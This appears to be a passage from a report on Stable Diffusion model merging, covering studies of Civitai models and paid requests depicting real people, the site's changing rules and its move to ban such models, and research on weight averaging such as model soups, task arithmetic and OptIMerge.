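Civitai's Bounties feature let users offer virtual currency for a model or image they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, gathered 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA and 30% for images, leaving about 8% for everything else, including whole checkpoints.

The third study covers more sites. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites with 99 keywords and used the language model GPT-5 to classify the results from their descriptions. They counted 23,947 models advertised for uses that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. Of these, 22,806 were LoRAs and 1,141 were checkpoints.

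The researchers could identify only 211 of the models as merges. They counted every LoRA as a fine-tune, so merging is better measured among checkpoints alone. The 211 merges made up 59% of the 357 checkpoints with a known method. There was no record of how the other 784 checkpoints were made.

Mixes and add-ons are also not always separate. In 63 of the 211 merges, the makers reported merging LoRAs into the checkpoint. Most of those LoRAs probably had nothing to do with real people, but merging one puts whatever it learned into a file that may have an unrelated name.

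### How many models depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues found that the targets were almost always women. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Many of the subjects were film and television actors or musicians, but over a thousand models had an Instagram tag, and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The uploaders were a fairly small group of 2,804 people, one of whom had posted 975 models.

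In a second part of the study, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that identifiable people were depicted by 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the models for Flux, a newer base model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The Civitai models in this part were all LoRAs, so the results can't be used to compare LoRAs with merges.

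It is harder to say how many of these models people made for sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 "nsfw". These low counts are weak evidence of non-sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not see what users did with the files after downloading them.

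Ghosh and colleagues confirmed that 323 of the paid requests, just under 7%, were for real people, and 289 of those were for women. They classed 24 of the 323 as sexual. That number is probably too low, because the language model they used for sorting rejected the most explicit pictures, so they could search those requests only by title and description. Four requesters said the person was themselves or their spouse, but nobody could verify this.

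The *Monet* count is much lower, at 935 models of real people across all eight sites. The two studies collected models differently, so the lower count does not show that such models had nearly disappeared. Wang and colleagues searched with ten keywords for each type of prohibited use, whereas Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag. The later data also run to May 2026, a year after Civitai banned the category.

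The *Monet* total of 23,947 includes anything that at least one of seven sites restricts, so much of it is drawings of copyrighted characters and legal adult content. This makes the total a poor guide to how many people the material has harmed. Some of the labels, which GPT-5 assigned, are also wrong: a check of 500 models against human judgement found errors in about 12% of them.

### Civitai's rules on real people

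Civitai tightened its rules in steps, usually under outside pressure. In late 2023, after an investigation by the news site 404 Media, it began blocking prompts on its own generator that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. Reporters who tested the filter for 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that it blocked some names but not others. In April 2024 the site also joined a set of child-safety commitments. Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* describes the companies' regular reporting on those commitments.

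At the end of 2024, Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people and removed a person's likeness if they asked. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that it did not clearly require consent for a model of someone, so an uploader could comply by keeping the example images decent. Hugging Face did require consent. The researchers found 11 Stable Diffusion models of real people there, compared with 799 on Civitai, although Hugging Face was also less popular for this kind of model.

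In August 2024 Civitai banned paid requests for content depicting real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found some after that date. The site's notice for such requests, which permitted only decent images and non-commercial use, appeared on 86% of the non-sexual ones and only 58% of the sexual ones.

Payment companies then forced larger changes. In April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped makers earning money from real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its card payment provider, and on 20 May Civitai announced that the provider had cut it off. Soon afterwards the site banned all models of real people, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

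Civitai also cited new laws, including the European Union's AI Act, as a reason for banning models of real people. In the United States, the Take It Down Act had become law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The AI Act mainly requires providers to label synthetic media. Neither law expressly forbids a website from hosting a model of a real person, so Civitai's ban went further than the laws it cited. The loss of card payments was probably the more urgent reason. The site said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return.

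### Copies on other sites

By then users had started saving the models elsewhere. CivArchive, an independent site, keeps model descriptions and links to copies of the files, many of them on Hugging Face. Civitai had published its stricter rules on 23 April 2025, and Wang and colleagues found a large number of new CivArchive entries dated the next day. Of the 8,318 models in their study that CivArchive listed, 997 were no longer on Civitai. New uploads to Civitai in the categories they studied hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

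After the May ban, users also moved more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face already prohibited such models but relied heavily on user reports to enforce its rules. Most of the archive repositories that Wang and colleagues examined had an empty or missing description.

Civitai's ban was still in place when Wang and colleagues compared the sites' policies in 2026. All seven sites with published rules prohibited or restricted models of real people, while CivArchive published no content rules. Enforcement was incomplete, and Ghosh and colleagues, writing in January 2026, could still find requests for real people on Civitai. The site also remained the largest host in the *Monet* study, with 10,678 of the models.

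### The argument over open sharing

Stability AI (2023) argued in a document for a US House hearing that open releases let developers freely use and adapt a model and build new applications from it, and merging is a clear example. Defenders of open releases can also point out that more than nine in ten of the Stable Diffusion models that Hawkins and colleagues examined did not depict an identifiable person. The May 2025 ban removed harmless likenesses along with abusive ones, largely because a payment company wanted stricter rules.

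Critics answer that the person depicted has no say. One file can produce any number of pictures, and once people have downloaded it, nobody can recall it or make its users apply a filter. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent in the model cards they examined. They propose that sites demand evidence of consent before hosting such a model and ban the small group of users who upload most of them.

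These arguments are mostly about different files, so they conflict less than they seem to. The evidence of harm is strongest for LoRAs of named people, and a site can require consent for those without restricting merges of general models. Checkpoints that already contain someone's likeness are harder cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that sites share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, so that other sites can recognise copies. But an ordinary fingerprint matches only an identical file, and merging changes the file's weights. To find a banned model inside a mix, a site would need to compare the weights themselves, as modelDNA does for language models.

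## What research on weight averaging shows, 2022–26

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues described a tested method for averaging fine-tunes in *Model soups* (March 2022), six months before the web UI had a checkpoint merger. They worked mainly on image classifiers, which sort photographs into fixed categories. People who fine-tune a classifier usually train many versions with different settings, keep the most accurate and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the versions' weights and called the result a model soup.

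The simplest kind, a uniform soup, is an equal average of all the fine-tunes. A few bad ingredients can spoil it, so they preferred a greedy soup, which they made like this:

1. Set aside about 2% of the training pictures and fine-tune the model many times on the rest.
2. Measure each fine-tune's accuracy on the held-out pictures and rank them from best to worst.
3. Start the soup with the best one.
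4. Average in the next one on the list. Keep it if accuracy on the held-out pictures stays the same or rises, and otherwise take it out again. Continue to the end of the list.

A greedy soup therefore can't do worse than the best fine-tune on the held-out pictures. It could still do worse on new ones, so the researchers tested it on a separate set. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP to process prompts.

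| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five less familiar test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fine-tune | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Soup with a learned ratio for each layer | 81.37% | 50.87% |

The greedy soup kept only five of the 72 fine-tunes. The soup in the last row is the closest counterpart to block-weighted merging, except that an optimisation program chose the ratios. It beat a soup with one learned ratio per model by about half a point. With a much larger classifier, a greedy soup of 14 fine-tunes reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, though only 0.22 points above the single fine-tune the researchers would otherwise have picked.

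### Why averaging can work

If each setting of a model's weights is a location in a landscape, and the height there is the model's error, then training moves the model downhill. If two models end up in separate valleys, their average may lie on the ridge between them. Wortsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which two networks started with the same weights but trained on ImageNet's pictures in a different order. Their average did no better than guessing. When the networks shared the early part of their training, averaging did no harm.

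Fine-tunes of the same base model share all of its training, so their weights usually stay in the same low-error region. Wortsman and colleagues mapped the error across the plane through the weights of CLIP and two of its fine-tunes. They found a single low-error region, and none of the three models was at its lowest point. Averaging helped more when the two fine-tunes had moved away from the base in more different directions. But fine-tunes trained at high learning rates, which change the weights in large steps, could have an area of higher error between them. A common base makes a good average likely but not certain, and heavily altered fine-tunes are riskier to merge.

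Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Soup*, give another explanation, which applies directly to Stable Diffusion. At each step in making a picture, the U-Net predicts the noise to remove. If fine-tuning changes the weights w by only a small amount Δ, the prediction changes roughly in proportion:

prediction(w + Δ) ≈ prediction(w) + slope × Δ

Averaging two fine-tunes of the same base model gives the weights w + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, where w is the base model's weights and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from each fine-tune. The merged model's prediction should therefore be about halfway between theirs. If they predict 0.60 and 0.30 for one point in the picture, it should predict about 0.45. Using the merged model should then be like running both fine-tunes and averaging their predictions, but with the memory and time needed for only one.

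Biggs and colleagues derive that an equal average of two models generates a given picture in proportion to the geometric mean of the parents' frequencies. Suppose one parent generates a picture 16 times in a million and the other only once. A model trained on both parents' training images would generate it 8.5 times in a million. For the averaged model, the figure is √(16 × 1) = 4, before all the frequencies are rescaled to add up to one. A mix therefore favours pictures that both parents generate fairly often, and loses those that one parent never generates.

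### How soups differ from mixes

The main soups combined models trained on the same pictures for the same task, selected using a measured score. Hobbyists merged models trained on different pictures, such as anime and photographs, and judged the results by eye. The greedy soup method automatically leaves out a model that lowers the score, but hobbyists notice damage only if it shows in their test pictures. Held-out tests catch mistakes like the Chinese guide's unreliable recipe for repairing hands. However, hobbyists had no equivalent of ImageNet's labels, because nobody can label the correct appearance of a watercolour anime portrait.

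At least one early mixer, eyriewow, used academic work in a merging script, whose wise-ft code comes from a paper by Wortsman and other researchers that predates *Model soups*. That isn't evidence that eyriewow had read *Model soups*, and moorehousew could have thought of weighted averaging independently, since it is a simple idea.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Hobbyists had add difference about two months before researchers published the same formula. In December, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector τ as a fine-tune's weights minus its base's weights. Multiplied by a scale λ, it can be added to any model θ with the same architecture:

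θ_new = θ + λτ

The formula θ + λτ is the same as A + α(B − C), with A for θ, α for λ and B − C for τ. The hobbyists' recipe for an anime inpainting model moved a task vector from one model to another. Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted task vectors, which moves a model away from what the fine-tune learned. They added several at once to make models that could do several tasks, sometimes better than the separate fine-tunes.

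According to *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023), task arithmetic depends on "weight disentanglement", meaning that each task vector changes the model's output only for its own kind of input. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a similar pattern inside the network, where adding two task vectors produces roughly the sum of the features that each produces alone. Two art styles are probably harder to combine this way than two classification tasks, because each style affects nearly every picture.

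Some users had worried that add difference was just breaking models, and a later test shows that it can when the weight λ is too high. In *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) compared eight merging methods on 24 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 2.1, each trained on one category in one style, such as fruit in quick drawings. The base model scored 31.8 on how well its pictures matched their prompts. Adding all 24 task vectors lowered the score to 31.7 at λ = 0.1, 27.4 at λ = 0.2 and 22.5 at λ = 0.5.

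The collapse happened because the merge added too much in total. Adding 24 vectors at λ = 0.1 gives 2.4 times their average. A plain average uses λ = 1/24, or about 0.04, and scored 33.0. With only three LoRAs and a tuned λ, task arithmetic scored 34.4, compared with 33.7 for averaging.

### Tests on image generators

Biggs and colleagues at Amazon ran the first close test of model soups on an image generator. They fine-tuned nine copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, each on about a thousand attractive pictures from one category, such as animals, food or vehicles. They compared the average of the nine with a single model trained on all the pictures. A second experiment used five sets of pictures chosen for their looks, each set lower in quality than the last.

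Two of the measures were TIFA, which uses a question-answering model to check whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, and ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like the picture.

| Model | Categories: TIFA | Categories: Image Reward | Attractive pictures: TIFA | Attractive pictures: Image Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 85.5 | 0.30 | 85.5 | 0.30 |
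| Best single fine-tune on each measure | 86.0 | 0.42 | 86.5 | 0.54 |
| One model trained on all the pictures | 85.5 | 0.34 | 85.6 | 0.37 |
| Equal average | 86.2 | 0.45 | 86.8 | 0.59 |

The averaged model did better in every comparison in the table, but the jointly trained model was a weak baseline. In the second experiment, the jointly trained model scored below all five separate fine-tunes on both measures, and its Image Reward fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as the researchers added more sets. Biggs and colleagues argue that averaging counteracts overfitting. Better-tuned joint training might have narrowed the gap.

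Tam and colleagues found the same ordering with their 24 LoRAs, where averaging scored 33.0 and joint training 32.2. They also tested 120 combinations of category and style on which no LoRA had trained. This was closer to what hobbyists did, since they often wanted one model's subjects in another model's style. Averaging scored higher again, at 32.8 to 32.2. More elaborate methods improved little on averaging, and several needed extra data or statistics that people rarely publish with their models. However, these scores measure how well a picture matches its prompt, which it can do without keeping much of a parent model's style.

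To combine styles, Biggs and colleagues averaged a model trained on Pokémon illustrations with one trained on rough sketches, and got cartoon characters in line art. They show example pictures but give no scores. They describe weight averaging as unexplored for diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. That could be true only of published research, since hobbyists had been mixing styles this way since 2022.

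### Taking a model back out

The same arithmetic can remove a model from a mix. If model B makes up a share k of the mix, the weights without it are (mix − kB) / (1 − k). For the example weight of 0.32, made from 70% of 0.20 and 30% of 0.60, this gives (0.32 − 0.18) / 0.7 = 0.20, the other parent's weight. Biggs and colleagues propose this for when a data supplier withdraws its pictures. When they left out any one of the nine categories, the Image Reward dropped from 0.45 to 0.44 at worst.

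In principle, someone could remove NovelAI's leaked model from an anime mix in this way. They would need the exact file and its exact share of the mix, including any share that came in through other merged models. Biggs and colleagues had both because they trained every model in their merges themselves.

Averaging can also make a model less likely to reproduce its training pictures, which matters under the Munich court's reasoning about memorised works. Biggs and colleagues trained two models on different parts of a set of Pokémon pictures. Each model reproduced some of the pictures it was trained on, while their average generated pictures further from the originals. Their theoretical guarantee covers only pictures that were in one parent's training set but not the other's. The parents of popular anime mixes often shared ancestors, so the same picture could have influenced both.

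### Where the approximation fails

Running two models side by side can test the explanation based on small changes. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) did this in *ScoreFusion* with two fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion XL, one that generated White men and one that generated East Asian women. They used the same prompt throughout, asking for a photo of a mathematics scientist. One method averaged the two models' predictions at every step, and the other merged their weights, as users of the web UI do.

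Merging two models' weights would produce the same pictures as averaging their predictions if the approximation were exact, but Liu and colleagues found visible differences. They started each picture from the same noise and raised the second model's share in steps of 20 percentage points. Averaging the predictions changed one person gradually into another, while merging the weights changed the person abruptly between 20% and 40%. The researchers point out that the approximation holds only for small differences in weights, and that its errors can grow over the many steps of making a picture.

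Equal movements of the slider don't necessarily produce equal changes in the picture, which helps explain why hobbyists relied on trial and error. The test covered only one pair of models and one prompt, so it doesn't show how common sudden jumps are.

### Searching for a recipe

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, by Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI (2024), says that for some time the most popular Stable Diffusion models were enthusiasts' merges, not the base models or fine-tunes, but gives no download figures. It also notes that many people consider merging a "black art or alchemy".

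Researchers used an evolutionary search instead of intuition to choose merge settings. A program tries a set of settings, scores the merged model, and uses the best results to choose the next settings. The researchers merged a Japanese language model with two English models good at mathematics. The program made 1,000 attempts, scoring each on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese, and the researchers then tested the best merge on 250 other problems. It solved 52%, compared with 30% for the best parent. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2% at most, and the best merge with unoptimised settings reached 35.2%.

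The winning shares added up to nearly 2, which a weighted sum doesn't allow, so going beyond the parents' range can help when a score guides the search. Adding eight irrelevant models to a slightly modified search reduced the result from 50% to 40.8%, so the choice of parents still matters.

Hobbyists had automated the search for block weights too, and Akiba and colleagues later applied their method to images. Their EvoSDXL combined ordinary fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion XL with a version trained to generate pictures in very few steps. But the method needs a numerical score to optimize, and the look of a picture is much harder to score than a mathematics answer.

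### When one ratio is not enough

In November 2026, Shah, Pokle and colleagues at Google showed in *OptIMerge* (2026) that merging with a single ratio can fail badly. They merged diffusion models that repair photographs and came from the same base. One model removed motion blur, which smears a picture in one direction, and another corrected poor focus, which spreads it in all directions. The table shows how close the repaired pictures were to the sharp originals, as measured by PSNR, where higher is better, and LPIPS, an estimate of the visible difference, where lower is better.

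| Model | Motion blur: PSNR | Motion blur: LPIPS | Poor focus: PSNR | Poor focus: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 22.92 | 0.211 | 23.39 | 0.202 |
| One model trained on both tasks | 22.59 | 0.215 | 23.37 | 0.209 |
| Equal average | 20.88 | 0.290 | 23.15 | 0.264 |
| OptIMerge | 22.72 | 0.217 | 23.91 | 0.219 |

Changing the merge ratio didn't solve the problem. With 90% of the motion-blur model, the LPIPS was 0.213 for motion blur but 0.363 for poor focus. With 90% of the other model, it was 0.350 for motion blur and 0.211 for poor focus.

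OptIMerge learns its merging coefficients from 100 to 500 images while the two original models stay fixed. It can give each weight in the attention layers its own ratio and also adjusts the second model's features to align with the first's. The trainable parameters amount to less than 0.4% of the network's size, but learning them takes thousands of steps, so the method is not training-free.

When Shah and colleagues optimised only the attention layers, learned ratios reduced the LPIPS for motion blur from 0.290 to 0.261, and alignment improved it further to 0.227. Some features evidently no longer lined up, even though the models shared a base. Shah and colleagues also learned one ratio per block or layer, and these often went to 0 or 1, which takes the whole block or layer from one model. The handmade recipe for AbyssOrangeMix2 does the same in 15 of its 25 blocks.

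These results show that averaging can fail even when the models share a base, but they don't show how often style mixes fail. A blurred photograph has one correct repair, so any compromise between two skills counts as an error, but someone mixing anime with photography may want a compromise.

Shah and colleagues also ran a small test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that is closer to hobbyist mixes. They merged each of four models of specific subjects, such as a specific dog, with each of four style models, making 16 pairs. Similarity to the reference pictures averaged 0.825 for the separate subject models, 0.578 after equal averaging and 0.817 with OptIMerge. For styles, the figures were 0.798, 0.537 and 0.780.

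The test prompted for the subject and the style separately, so it measured whether the merged model could still produce each one, not whether it could draw the subject in the style. OptIMerge also learned its coefficients from the parent models' training pictures, which may have raised its scores. The subject models had trained on four or five pictures each and the style models on one each, so they resemble LoRAs for a single character or style more than the broad anime and photographic models behind the popular mixes.
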